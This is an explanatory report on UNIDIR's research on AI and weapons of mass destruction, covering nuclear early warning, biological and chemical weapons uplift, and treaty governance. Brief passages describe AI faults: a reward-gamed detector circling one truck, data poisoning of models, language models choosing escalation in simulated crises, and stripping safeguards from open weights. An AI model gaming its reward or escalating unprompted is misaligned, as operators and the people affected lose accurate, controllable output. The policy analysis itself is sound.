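# UNIDIR research on artificial intelligence and weapons of mass destruction

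## What UNIDIR is and how it studies AI and weapons of mass destruction

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), founded in 1980 and based in Geneva, studies disarmament, arms control and international security. It is part of the UN system, and its statute protects its autonomy. Almost all of its funding comes from voluntary contributions, mostly from governments. Part of its research concerns artificial intelligence (AI) and weapons of mass destruction. Its researchers study how AI could change the way nuclear-armed States detect attacks and make decisions, and whether it could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They also study what governments could do about these dangers, including using AI to check whether other States are keeping their commitments.

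UNIDIR cannot make or enforce rules. States negotiate treaties, and separate organisations carry out inspections, so UNIDIR's influence depends on governments taking up its ideas. The *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026), the institute's annual account to the General Assembly, gives an example from outside the nuclear field. Research on small armed uncrewed boats led to a proposal to widen the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments report arms transfers. UNIDIR also briefed the Security Council twice in 2025, once on AI.

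UNIDIR's publications do not state UN policy. *Entangled Frontiers* (He, 2026), a UNIDIR study of quantum technology and AI in defence, includes the institute's standard note that the views are the "sole responsibility of the individual author" and need not match those of the UN, UNIDIR, its staff or its sponsors. "UNIDIR found" is therefore shorthand for a finding that an author published through UNIDIR and that no State has agreed to.

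### Basic terms and treaties

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A nuclear weapon gets its force from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, a chemical weapon poisons people, and a biological weapon spreads disease or uses a toxin from a living organism. The three share a diplomatic category more than a technology. AI affects them in different ways, through software as different as programs that sort radar signals and programs that predict the shape of a protein.

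Much of the nuclear discussion is about nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the people, procedures and systems a State uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send or withhold orders. The chain begins with early warning, the satellites, radars and analysis that detect a possible missile attack and report it to decision-makers. AI can be part of this chain without having the authority to launch, most obviously as decision support, meaning software that sorts information or suggests options while a human formally decides. A leader with only minutes to act may have little information beyond what that software shows. A recurring worry is inadvertent escalation, in which error or misreading makes a conflict more severe without either side intending it.

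"Proliferation" has two meanings in this field. WMD proliferation is the spread of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the means to make them, to new States or groups. AI proliferation is the spread of AI capabilities to actors who may misuse them. AI proliferation may contribute to WMD proliferation, but a group can obtain a powerful AI model and still lack the materials, skills or intention to build a weapon. In biology, the type of model also matters. A general-purpose language model answers questions on almost any subject, while a biodesign tool is an AI model that predicts or designs biological molecules or systems.

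Each type of weapon has its own main treaty. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has three pillars: non-proliferation, disarmament and the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material in the States that have given up nuclear weapons under the treaty, but the NPT does not provide for inspecting the arsenals of the States that keep them. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit industrial plants and check the destruction of stockpiles. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans biological weapons but has no formal verification system.

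Verification is the gathering and assessment of evidence on whether a State is keeping an arms control commitment. The BWC has no verification system, so its members rely on confidence-building measures (CBMs), which are voluntary steps, such as sharing information or giving notice, that make a State's conduct easier for others to understand. According to the summary of a 2024 paper in UNIDIR's *Chemical and biological weapons*, a running list of the institute's work in that field, CBMs increase transparency but do not replace verification. A government could, for example, omit a laboratory from its annual reports.

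Nuclear risk reduction covers measures, such as crisis hotlines, that make nuclear use less likely while the weapons still exist. These measures appeal to governments that disagree about disarmament because adopting them doesn't require giving up any warheads.

### Money, staff and programmes

UNIDIR's income fell to $12.7 million in 2025 from $14.3 million the year before. It spent $13.6 million and covered the difference with money carried over from earlier years. In its *Roundup and Outlook 2026*, UNIDIR put voluntary contributions at 93 per cent of funding. The UN's regular budget supplied $786,422, nearly all of which paid for the posts of Director and Executive Officer.

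Forty-four donors contributed, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The European Union gave about $2.03 million and Germany $1.97 million, against roughly $150,000 from the United States, $100,000 from Russia and $20,000 from China. UNIDIR also refunded the United States about $300,000 in the same year, twice what it received. Microsoft, the only company on the 2025 donor list, gave $250,000. Donors tied 44 per cent of their money tightly to particular purposes, assigned another 49 per cent more loosely to a programme, and left 7 per cent for the institute to use as it chose. They therefore have considerable influence over which subjects UNIDIR can afford to study, though not necessarily over what its researchers conclude. This helps explain why the coverage of a subject like AI and WMD is uneven. On conservative assumptions, the institute projects a deficit of $4.2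 million for 2027.

With this budget, UNIDIR released 132 publications in 2025, 21 of them translations, and held 175 events. It had 77 full-time-equivalent posts across a central office, five research programmes and two projects. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme, with 10 posts, works to prevent the development, spread and use of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Security and Technology Programme, with 20.5 posts, studies emerging technologies, including AI, cybersecurity and quantum computing.

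UNIDIR's WMD Programme and its Security and Technology Programme have both worked on AI and WMD. According to the Director's account of 2025, the WMD Programme examined what new technologies, "especially artificial intelligence", mean for future biological and chemical threats. The Security and Technology Programme ran UNIDIR's first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics, which drew more than 500 people in Geneva and another 6,000 online. A third team, the project on a Middle East zone free of WMD, researched the impact of AI in that region. The division between programmes can be unclear even within a single topic. UNIDIR reports cyberbiosecurity, the protection of biological facilities against digital attack, under Security and Technology, but its 2025 paper on the subject has a serial number from the WMD series.

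UNIDIR's work on AI and WMD has no central volume. The Security and Technology Programme produced a 2023 study of AI risks that touches on nuclear command. UNIDIR and the BWC's secretariat run a series of technical briefings on emerging technologies for the treaty's members, and a 2026 compendium gathers proposals for reducing nuclear risk. In June 2026 UNIDIR (2026) introduced a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security as its permanent platform for AI governance in this area. The centre's activities, including the global conference and an online portal of national AI policies, cover security and military AI broadly, and none is specific to WMD.

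### The Science and Technology Watchtower

One project, the Science and Technology Watchtower, covers the subjects of both programmes. UNIDIR launched it in New York on 27 October 2025, alongside the meetings of the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. The European Union is funding it for three years, to 2028. UNIDIR says the project is meant to spot scientific and technological developments early and work out what they mean for disarmament, because innovation is moving faster than the rules. It monitors WMD, conventional arms, and information and communications technologies.

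Three expert networks support the work, one on nuclear weapons, one on chemical and biological weapons, and one on conventional arms and ammunition. Information technology is one of the three areas the project monitors, but it has no network of its own. Manpreet Sethi, who heads the nuclear programme at the Centre for Air Power Studies, and Hassan Elbahtimy of King's College London chair the nuclear network. Jonathan Forman of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States and Una Jakob of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt chair the chemical and biological network. The affiliations for Sethi and Forman come from *UNIDIR launches ‘Science and Technology Watchtower’ project*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. UNIDIR's own announcement lists Forman's laboratory post as Sethi's, apparently by mistake.

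In that announcement, UNIDIR (2026) promised continuous horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later. The networks would exchange findings, try out methods of monitoring technology and publish periodic assessments. UNIDIR also claimed that AI opens up access to hazardous biological and chemical designs, and that it could "revolutionize" the search for undeclared nuclear activities in satellite images. The announcement gives no evidence for either claim, as might be expected of a launch announcement. The periodic assessments should test claims like these.

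So far the project has produced mainly briefings. The first paper published under its name was the cyberbiosecurity paper by Louison Mazeaud and Andraz Kastelic, which came out in September 2025, seven weeks before the project's launch. They describe, for instance, how an intruder might alter an automated production process at a biological facility to make the product useless or harmful, and they propose that BWC members take up the subject in their working group. An online briefing on AI and the NPT followed in February 2026. UNIDIR's *The nuclear–AI nexus* (2026) records it as both a Watchtower event and part of a series preparing diplomats for that year's NPT review conference. The three panellists came from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the Rhode Island School of Design and the IAEA.

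Much of the rest is less closely related to AI and WMD. A March briefing, UNIDIR's *Electronic warfare and its implications for uncrewed systems* (2026), covered jamming and drones, including how jamming creates pressure to let drones pick their own targets. Later in March, UNIDIR introduced the project to policymakers and think tanks at a roundtable in Brussels, described in its *Monitoring the frontiers of innovation* (2026). An April meeting covered quantum technology and nuclear weapons, and UNIDIR's *Events* listed a June briefing on lasers and microwave weapons against drones. In October, UNIDIR published the paper *Electronic Warfare and Innovations in Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2026). None of the expert networks' periodic assessments appears among the new work that UNIDIR listed between early July and mid-September 2026, almost a year into the project.

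### What each kind of output can show

UNIDIR publishes several kinds of document under the same logo, and they do not carry the same weight.

In a desk study, researchers review published material and argue for a conclusion. Some desk studies also use interviews. A 2026 report on small arms technology, summarised in UNIDIR's *Science and technology*, drew on webinars, background research and conversations with experts from government, industry and elsewhere. A good desk study explains how a danger could arise and cites sources that readers can check. It cannot reveal what States keep secret, which is a serious limit in the nuclear field, where governments disclose little about their command systems. It also cannot establish how likely an accident is when few or no cases have been recorded.

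Event summaries record what participants said at a meeting. UNIDIR's summary of the April quantum meeting (UNIDIR, 2026) reports that unnamed participants considered quantum sensors among the most relevant near-term developments, because such sensors might one day make missile submarines easier to find. The summary does not include how many participants held this view or whether anyone objected. Other statements in it are unattributed, including the judgement that evidence from actual operations "remains thin", so a reader cannot tell whether that judgement is UNIDIR's or a speaker's. Such summaries are useful for learning which concerns people are raising, but they are weak evidence that a concern is well founded and even weaker evidence that UNIDIR endorses it.

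Compilations set out positions side by side. Some collect State proposals, as the 2026 compendium on nuclear risk does. Others collect the views of individuals. For a 2024 report on BWC verification, UNIDIR asked four experts, from India, Canada, Russia and the United States, the same three questions and published their answers as the experts' own views. A compilation of State proposals is good evidence that a government proposed an idea, and it makes it easy to see where rival governments' proposals overlap. But a proposal's inclusion does not mean that other States accept it or that anyone has tried it.

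Exercises come closest to a test. In a tabletop exercise, participants work through a hypothetical crisis. UNIDIR plans to use this method to evaluate risk reduction measures. Participants know that nothing real is at stake, so their choices are only a rough guide to what leaders would do. In a field exercise, people carry out an inspection procedure at an actual site with real equipment. This can expose practical faults that no desk study would find, such as an instrument that fails in the cold or a step that takes three times as long as planned. Because the host has agreed to cooperate, success is evidence that the procedure works when both sides want it to, but does not show how it would perform against a State with something to hide.

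## AI in nuclear command and early warning

UNIDIR's fullest analysis of AI and nuclear risk is *AI and International Security*, a 2023 desk study by Puscas. It classifies the dangers that AI creates for peace between States, based on published research and interviews with seven experts. Governments could use the classification in discussions of confidence-building measures. Fewer than three of the study's nearly sixty pages cover nuclear weapons, and most of the rest concerns military AI in general.

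The study has two parts. The first covers faults in the technology and in how people use it, with chapters on safety, cybersecurity and human–machine interaction. The second covers how those faults could affect relations between States, with chapters on miscalculation, escalation and proliferation. The proliferation chapter includes AI's possible role in spreading biological and chemical weapons.

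### From technical faults to conflict

Safety faults are unintended. A model may be brittle: it works well in the conditions it learned from and fails outside them. Software that learned to recognise ships from thousands of images may miss them in unfamiliar weather. Engineers can also specify a task badly. Puscas imagines a system that is rewarded for each military truck it detects and learns to circle a single truck, counting it repeatedly.

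Cybersecurity faults involve an attacker, who can work out how to manipulate a model by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs. Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from. Defenders can't always patch a model as they would ordinary software, so they may have to retrain it, and fixing one vulnerability can create another.

People can also misuse a system that works as its designers intended. The best-known problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. An operator may overlook a danger because the machine gives no alert, or follow bad advice without checking it. Puscas's main example is the US Army's Patriot air defence system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18 in 2003, killing three people. Operators could veto the computer's choice, but they had little real chance to do so because they had only ten seconds, the displays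 were confusing and the crews lacked proper training. Earlier exercises had shown that the system could mistake an aircraft for a missile, but nobody fixed the problem or added it to the training. Puscas attributes the deaths to this mix of causes and not to a failure of the system itself, which seems generous given the known fault.

In the chapter on miscalculation, Puscas considers how such faults could lead a government to misread an adversary or a situation. Intelligence agencies use AI to sort satellite images and public sources, and language models can summarise the results. If the data is biased or a model invents a detail, the error may reach a commander as part of a finished assessment. Forecasting and battle-management software also predicts what an enemy will do or suggests a response. People under stress tend to trust such systems more, and polished graphics may increase that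 trust. Competition over AI can also lead States to misjudge one another's strength. The chapter does not discuss nuclear weapons.

In the chapter on escalation, Puscas distinguishes deliberate escalation from accidental escalation, such as when someone uses a weapon incorrectly. Puscas also uses "inadvertent" more narrowly than usual, for when a State acts on purpose but doesn't realise it has crossed a line that matters to its adversary.

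AI could contribute to unintended escalation by malfunctioning, for example if a targeting system fires on the wrong target. It could also do so while working properly, if autonomous weapons act too fast for anyone to intervene or a system chooses an action that a commander would have rejected. Puscas acknowledges that accidental wars have been relatively rare because leaders in tense moments have usually looked for a way out, but an automated system might respond without that reluctance. These arguments apply to military AI of every kind.

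### The nuclear part of the study

Puscas's escalation chapter also discusses nuclear weapons and treats early warning as an especially attractive use of AI. Computer vision could spot unusual movements of troops or equipment, and other software could process sensor data faster and detect anomalies. But a system could also mistake ordinary activity for preparation for an attack. A government might then raise its alert level, and its adversary might notice the change.

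Puscas expects States to be slower to adopt AI in nuclear command and control, because the technology is too vulnerable and unpredictable. AI seems more likely to affect delivery, for instance in uncrewed aircraft that carry nuclear weapons. Given the secrecy around nuclear command and control, these are informed judgements about what is plausible, and Puscas does not estimate how likely these developments are.

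One scenario in the study begins with an air defence system that mistakes an unusual glare on the horizon for a missile attack. With eight seconds to respond, it starts launching interceptors. Other States' early-warning systems detect the launch, and those States may order counter-attacks. In an extreme version, data poisoning has corrupted the software of an autonomous platform armed with nuclear weapons, so the platform mistakes another State's rocket test for the start of a nuclear attack and launches. It is doubtful that another government would mistake defensive interceptors for an attack on itself and retaliate without further checks, as the first version requires. The extreme version assumes that a State has given a machine the power to launch nuclear weapons.

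### UNIDIR's work before and after 2023

Many of these concerns are older than the current interest in AI. *The Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* (Wan, Kastelic and Krabill, 2021) examines how cyber operations could lead to nuclear use, beginning with the history of computers in nuclear systems. The United States started building automated warning and defence systems in the 1950s, and false alarms followed. Computers misidentified natural phenomena as missile launches, sensors tracked missiles in training exercises and wrongly showed them heading for the homeland, and faulty chips and circuit cards produced spurious warnings. None of these incidents led to a nuclear response, although decision-makers sometimes had to consider one. Most of the known cases are American because the United States has declassified more records, so the full number is probably higher.

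Wan and colleagues traced the danger partly to complex, tightly coupled systems, in which a fault in one part can spread quickly to others. They expected modernisation to bring more machine learning into nuclear systems, and warned that even engineers might not fully understand the new systems. Puscas later described in much more detail how such systems fail and how people misuse them.

The 2021 paper examined which cyber operations might provoke a nuclear response. It concluded that States' thresholds for such a response probably begin with threats to their ability to retaliate, including the systems that support it. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, for example, listed attacks on warning systems among the circumstances in which the United States might consider nuclear use. Such thresholds add to the risk of using AI for early warning. An intruder who tampered with a warning model could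 cause a false alarm, and a State that discovered the intrusion could interpret it as the start of an attack.

UNIDIR returned to the subject in 2025, in a submission to the UN Secretary-General under General Assembly resolution 79/239, which had invited views on military AI. In the submission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications for International Peace*, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues cover all WMD in a three-paragraph box. They report that the nuclear debate has concentrated on NC3 and that nuclear-armed States face growing pressure to exclude or limit AI there. They caution that secrecy and complexity make detailed discussion "speculative to a degree".

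Elsewhere in the submission, Persi Paoli and colleagues describe "flash wars", in which opposing AI systems react to each other within microseconds and a crisis grows before commanders can step in. They think AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make this more plausible. This passage is about military AI in general. On nuclear weapons, the 2025 submission is more cautious and much less detailed than the 2023 study.

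### Where AI could enter the chain

"AI in nuclear command" can mean using AI to analyse sensor data, prepare intelligence, advise decision-makers or carry messages, or giving it the authority to launch. These uses differ in their benefits and in how an error would reach a human decision.

*Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, a review by the independent Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024), reports that missile early-warning systems already use a simple form of AI to analyse sensor data. This rule-based AI follows instructions written by programmers to identify launches and calculate trajectories, and human operators then check the results. Machine learning could make detection faster and more precise. But if the software classified a harmless signal as a missile, an operator would have little time to confirm or reject the warning, and a leader might see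 only the software's conclusion.

AI can search far more intelligence material than human analysts can, and it may find patterns they would miss. But false reports can contaminate the public sources that agencies rely on, and a model could misclassify an exercise as mobilisation. These errors would affect decisions more slowly than a false alarm from a sensor. Leaders might spend weeks believing an attack was likely, which would make them readier to believe a later sensor alarm.

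Supporters of AI decision support hope it will help commanders make faster and better-informed choices. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (June 2025) distinguishes systems that describe a situation from those that predict events and those that recommend actions. Bad recommendations are the obvious danger, but a description can also influence a leader's decision, for example by omitting evidence for an innocent explanation. SIPRI considers AI better suited to problems governed by physical laws, such as where a missile will land, than to judging what an adversary intends. It also cites a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which language models often chose escalatory options in fictional crises. Today's models are much more capable, so that result may not hold for them.

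In communications, the hope is that AI will help orders get through securely even when some links have failed. SIPRI reports that rule-based AI already helps maintain robust communication paths and transmit launch orders. A fault could delay or alter a message, or cut off a command post. People at either end might mistake the silence for the start of an attack.

Automated launch authority is meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack has killed a country's leaders. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to protect its ability to strike back. Command rockets would send launch orders to missile silos, which could then fire without human intervention. According to Wan and colleagues, Perimeter also appears to have had a fully automatic mode, known as Dead Hand, but by all indications nobody ever activated it. Once switched on, a system like this could launch in response to a falsely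 detected attack without any further human decision.

### Why most alarms can be false

Real attacks are extremely rare, so even a very accurate early-warning detector can produce far more false alarms than correct warnings. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from UNIDIR.

Suppose that one observation window in a million contains a real attack. A detector catches 99.9 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the windows that contain no attack. Over a million windows, the expected results are:

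- Real alarms: 1 × 0.999 = 0.999
- False alarms: 999,999 × 0.001 = 999.999
- Chance that an alarm is real: 0.999 ÷ (0.999 + 999.999) ≈ 0.001, or about one in a thousand

If each window lasted one minute, a million would span just under two years, and the detector would give more than one false alarm a day. Operators would soon learn to ignore it, which would be dangerous in a real attack. Nobody knows the true frequency of attacks, but if it is lower than one window in a million, an even smaller share of alarms would be real.

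A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. Suppose a satellite and a radar both perform like the detector above. Both would give a false alarm in the same window about once in a million windows (0.001 × 0.001), which is about as often as a real attack occurs. If both raised the alarm, there would be a roughly even chance that the attack was real. If a third independent sensor agreed, the chance would rise to about 99.9 per cent.

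Much of this benefit disappears if the sensors can fail for the same reason. If a tenth of each sensor's false alarms came from a shared cause that triggered both at once, only about one double alarm in a hundred would be real. Two sensors could share such a weakness if the same AI model interpreted the data from both, or if separate models had learned from the same flawed data.

Beliefs about the adversary also affect how people interpret an alarm. If faulty intelligence convinced leaders that one window in a thousand contained an attack, they would calculate an even chance that a single detector's alarm was real. The detector would be no more accurate than before, and the true chance that the alarm was real would still be one in a thousand.

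A human operator can act as another check if the operator has information the machine lacks or a reason to doubt it. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov chose not to report what turned out to be a false nuclear alarm. But an operator who has very little time and only the machine's display to go on, much like the Patriot crews, adds hardly any independent evidence.

How much time people have to discover a mistake depends partly on nuclear policy. Russia and the United States keep some weapons ready to launch within minutes of a warning. China and India typically store warheads separately from their launchers in peacetime, so they would need longer to launch. SIPRI suggests requiring human authorisation at several points before any nuclear use and training operators to compare information from different sources. These checks work best when the people involved do not all depend on the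 same software.

### Practical limits and the risk from non-nuclear AI

States may be slow to put advanced AI into nuclear systems. SIPRI lists several obstacles:

- AI models produce confident errors, and people often can't trace how a model reached its answer.
- Attackers can manipulate the data a model learns from or the inputs it receives.
- There have been few nuclear crises to provide training data.
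- Older military systems would need extensive changes before they could run large AI models.
- Some States lack reliable access to advanced chips. Russia, for instance, relies on imports.

Some experts therefore expect nuclear forces to keep using rule-based AI, which is more predictable. Researchers at Russia's defence ministry have raised similar concerns about using current AI models in the country's Strategic Rocket Forces. All this supports Puscas's expectation that AI will enter nuclear command slowly. But SIPRI's technical assessment dates from September 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since then, so unreliable output may now be less of an obstacle. The shortage of data is harder to overcome, because no country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack that a model could learn from. Developers can simulate attacks, but a model trained on simulations may also learn their errors.

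Keeping AI out of nuclear systems would not remove the risk, because conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment. US early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with nuclear or conventional warheads. A State could, for conventional purposes, use AI in a cyberattack on an early-warning satellite, and the adversary could respond as if the attack targeted its nuclear forces.

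AI could also make conventional weapons better at finding and destroying nuclear forces, including mobile launchers and submarines. A State that feared losing its nuclear weapons this way might feel pressure to use them first. SIPRI sees more danger for smaller arsenals, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, and expects key parts of the larger, more advanced forces to still be able to survive an attack in the near term. Ukraine has already used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists uncrewed aircraft among the aerospace attacks that could lead to nuclear use.

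Puscas makes the same argument about non-nuclear weapons more briefly. Puscas's pages on nuclear weapons rely heavily on a 2020 SIPRI study, and SIPRI cites Puscas, so the agreement between UNIDIR and SIPRI is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent sources would be.

### What States have promised about human control

According to SIPRI, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed States had explicitly said by June 2025 that they intended to keep human control over decisions on nuclear use. The sources it cites identify four. France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the commitment in a joint 2022 working paper for the NPT review conference, and China made it in November 2024, when President Xi Jinping met President Joe Biden in Lima. SIPRI also cites a document from a 2024 summit on military AI, which may account for a fifth State, but SIPRI does not name one. It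 cites no individual statement from Russia, India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan.

A promise of human control covers who makes the final decision, but not necessarily the information that person relies on. A president could keep the promise even if AI detected the supposed missile, assessed the enemy's intentions and listed the possible responses. SIPRI is therefore less concerned that AI will remove humans from the process than that it will undermine the conditions they need to exercise judgement.

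Broader wording narrows this gap but does not close it. The February 2023 US declaration on military AI, which Puscas quotes, called for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That covers the information a leader receives, but a State could satisfy it by having an officer approve whatever the software produced. Persi Paoli and colleagues report that several unnamed nuclear-armed States have said they have no plans to integrate AI into nuclear decision-making. A government could say this truthfully and still use AI for early warning if it regarded early warning as separate from the decision.

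## AI and the spread of biological and chemical weapons

The final chapter of Puscas's 2023 study covers proliferation and includes about a page on biological and chemical weapons. Puscas argues that AI could enable more people to work in the life sciences. Language models can explain difficult concepts, and AI may also reduce the need for tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through laboratory work and can't easily get from a book. Researchers looking for medicines use other models to propose new molecules and proteins, but these models could also help someone design a poison or a more dangerous pathogen.

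Puscas cites no known case of a weapons programme using AI. The most concrete evidence is a 2022 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, in which researchers used commercial and open-source software to design new molecules, many of them apparently toxic. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the molecules. Puscas considers the remaining barriers to production small, because companies around the world offer chemical synthesis. This claim, which the experiment did not test, is the most disputable part of the argument.

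Puscas says little about how the effect would differ between a State and a small group. A State with laboratories and trained chemists could already do much of this work, so AI would mainly save it time. A small group might gain more because it might otherwise be unable to start, but it would also have the most left to do once it had a design. Puscas concedes that the worst scenarios remain partly speculative but argues that existing technology gives enough reason for concern.

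*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes biodesign tools as a different "threat surface" from language models. Biodesign tools can give researchers insights that once took years of experiments, but someone could also use them to develop new pathogens or get around existing medical countermeasures. A beginner can question a language model in ordinary words, but a biodesign tool's output is usually of little use to anyone who can't interpret it and test it in a laboratory.

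### From a design to a weapon

For *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) asked specialists about AI and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Over a year, they reviewed the literature, interviewed experts, held a workshop and ran a survey of about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Most of the core questions on biological weapons received 29 to 53 answers each, and those on chemical weapons 17 to 34. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries. A US defence agency paid for the research. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a non-governmental research centre, released the report in January 2026, four months after the date on its cover.

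The experts broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". It helps people who already have skills and resources much more than it helps novices. Bajema and Zarka divide making and using a weapon into research, acquisition, production, weaponisation and delivery. AI helps most with research, which is largely digital. It helps less in the later stages, where living organisms behave unpredictably, chemicals react in unforeseen ways, and a process that works on a small scale may fail on a larger one. There is also little data for training a model to weaponise a biological agent, because that work has hardly any civilian use.

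This contradicts Puscas's view that the barriers between design and production are small. Both positions rest on judgement, but the Vienna study has the broader base and examines the later stages in more detail. An attacker has to get through all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group must complete five stages and has a one-in-five chance of completing each, independently of the others. Its chance of completing all five would be:

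- Without AI: 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,100
- If AI made the first stage certain: 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or 1 in 625
- If AI doubled the chance of success at every stage: 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.010, or about 1 in 98

Perfect help with the design makes success five times as likely in this example, while moderate help at every stage makes it 32 times as likely. A model that could guide someone through practical setbacks would therefore be more worrying than one that only produced excellent designs.

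The total danger also depends on how many people try to use these weapons. Bajema and Zarka think much of the literature neglects intent. Few non-State groups have moved from interest in biological weapons to action, even though relevant information has become easier to find over three decades. Most attackers use methods they know, and conventional weapons are easier to obtain and control. The experts saw more immediate dangers in AI's ability to help plan an attack and to spread disinformation. Disinformation could cause panic and hamper the public health response even after a small attack. But intent can change, and a rare attempt could still kill a great many people.

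### What newer models change

The survey records opinions that experts gave in 2025 or earlier, and these may be out of date because AI has improved a great deal since. The experts doubted that novices would benefit partly because models make plausible errors that a beginner can't recognise, and that protection has probably weakened. Obtaining controlled materials, equipping a laboratory and learning to work safely in it remain difficult. Bajema and Zarka expected that AI's role could grow dramatically if models mastered the underlying sciences, and that robots could take over some of the manual work.

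AI developers were already less confident than the experts. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the model would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. Both companies described this as a precaution and did not claim to have proof of the danger. The decision is reasonable, since proof might come only after someone had misused the model, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is.

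In January 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a meeting where experts in AI, biology and policy found bottlenecks in understanding and detecting threats at the intersection of AI and biology, particularly deliberate misuse. Bajema and Zarka recommend testing many models frequently for "uplift", which is how much AI improves what a less skilled person can do. A useful test would give one group of novices an AI model and another only the internet, and have both attempt harmless laboratory tasks. This would measure practical skill better than a written exam, but it would not cover acquisition or delivery.

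### The spread of AI itself

The spread of AI is a separate issue from its use in weapons programmes. Puscas notes that people can repurpose existing AI software cheaply, which makes it hard to keep from hostile States or groups. But a State could use a model it had built itself in a weapons programme, without AI spreading to anyone new.

Controls on dangerous materials can stop a would-be attacker even if everyone has access to capable AI. Securing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can prevent many kinds of misuse at once, but only if the developer hasn't already published them. Once the weights are public, users may also be able to remove the safeguards built into the model.

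UNIDIR announced a project on this second problem in August 2025. *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) says the policy debate had been largely limited to autonomous weapons reaching non-State groups. The project's first phase, planned for 2025 and 2026, is to map how such groups could obtain, adapt and misuse AI. The second, planned for 2026, is to assess whether existing measures, such as export controls and information exchanges, can deal with these routes, including where national law enforcement falls short. UNIDIR would then make recommendations to governments, international bodies and industry.

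UNIDIR breaks AI down into its value chain, the software, hardware, data and skilled people that go into a working system, and looks for points where someone could divert or misuse them. These points differ by application, so UNIDIR chose two case studies. One covers autonomous weapons, especially commercial uncrewed vehicles converted for combat, and the other covers malicious uses of language models, especially open-source ones. Governments can try to control the sale of the vehicles and electronics needed for a drone conversion. Misusing an open model takes only a download and enough computing power to run it, so export controls designed for physical goods offer much less protection.

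Neither case study is specifically about biological or chemical weapons. The one on language models could cover them, but neither covers biodesign tools, which have different users and need different data. UNIDIR appears to have published no results from either phase by early December 2026, so the project has so far contributed only a way of dividing up the problem.

UNIDIR's *Agentic AI and International Security*, published on 5 November 2026, covers AI agents, their risks to international peace and security, and ways of governing them. UNIDIR's one-sentence description of the paper does not mention WMD, but the subject is relevant because an agent that can search for information, use scientific software and correct its own mistakes could help with more stages of a weapons project than a model that only answers questions.

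### Why the Biological Weapons Convention struggles with AI

Existing law appears to cover biological weapons designed with AI. *Biological Weapons* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, describes the prohibition in the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) as comprehensive. A pathogen intended for use as a weapon is illegal whether it was designed with AI or taken from nature. The difficulty is noticing a danger and agreeing on a response.

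The treaty's members hold a review conference roughly every five years and decide by consensus. They also meet between conferences, but they have no standing scientific body to assess whether a new AI tool matters. Each government relies on its own experts, and some have few who understand both AI and biology. Governments can therefore disagree about what a tool does before they discuss whether to restrict it.

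The BWC has no inspectors to send if one State suspects another of using AI in a weapons programme. From the outside, the work could look like vaccine research. Inspectors would help, but they would have trouble assessing the software, which leaves no stockpile and may have mostly legitimate uses. The treaty also binds only States, so stopping a private group depends largely on national laws, which Article IV requires members to adopt, and on how well governments enforce them.

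UNIDIR and the Biological Weapons Convention's small secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, have tried to fill part of the gap with online briefings. UNIDIR's *Technical Briefs series on emerging technologies and the Biological Weapons Convention* brings scientists and diplomats together to draw up policy options based on technical developments. The options are meant for the Working Group where members negotiate how to strengthen the treaty, especially the diplomats who lead its discussions on science and technology.

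### Proposals from the online briefings

UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025) records a session on biodesign tools from 26 November 2025. The speakers were Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Geoffrey Otim of SynBio Africa, Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe and Yensi Flores Bueso of University College Cork. Nelson, Otim and Zakaria's written proposals appear in UNIDIR's *Panelists’ Recommendations* (2026).

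Nelson wanted members to set up a science and technology advisory mechanism and to make AI and the life sciences its first subject. Nelson argued that AI developers update models within weeks while diplomatic cycles take years, so members should not spend another year choosing a topic after they create the mechanism. Nelson also wanted codes of conduct to cover AI engineers. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a voluntary code for scientists, are mainly about laboratory work, but the people who train and release biological models may never enter a laboratory.

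Nelson also proposed counting cloud computing and secure access to AI models as assistance under Article X, in which members promise to cooperate on the peaceful uses of biology. Poorer countries could then use advanced tools without receiving hardware or model weights that might spread further. But the provider could still monitor the work or cut off access, and a government might not want its researchers to depend on a foreign company.

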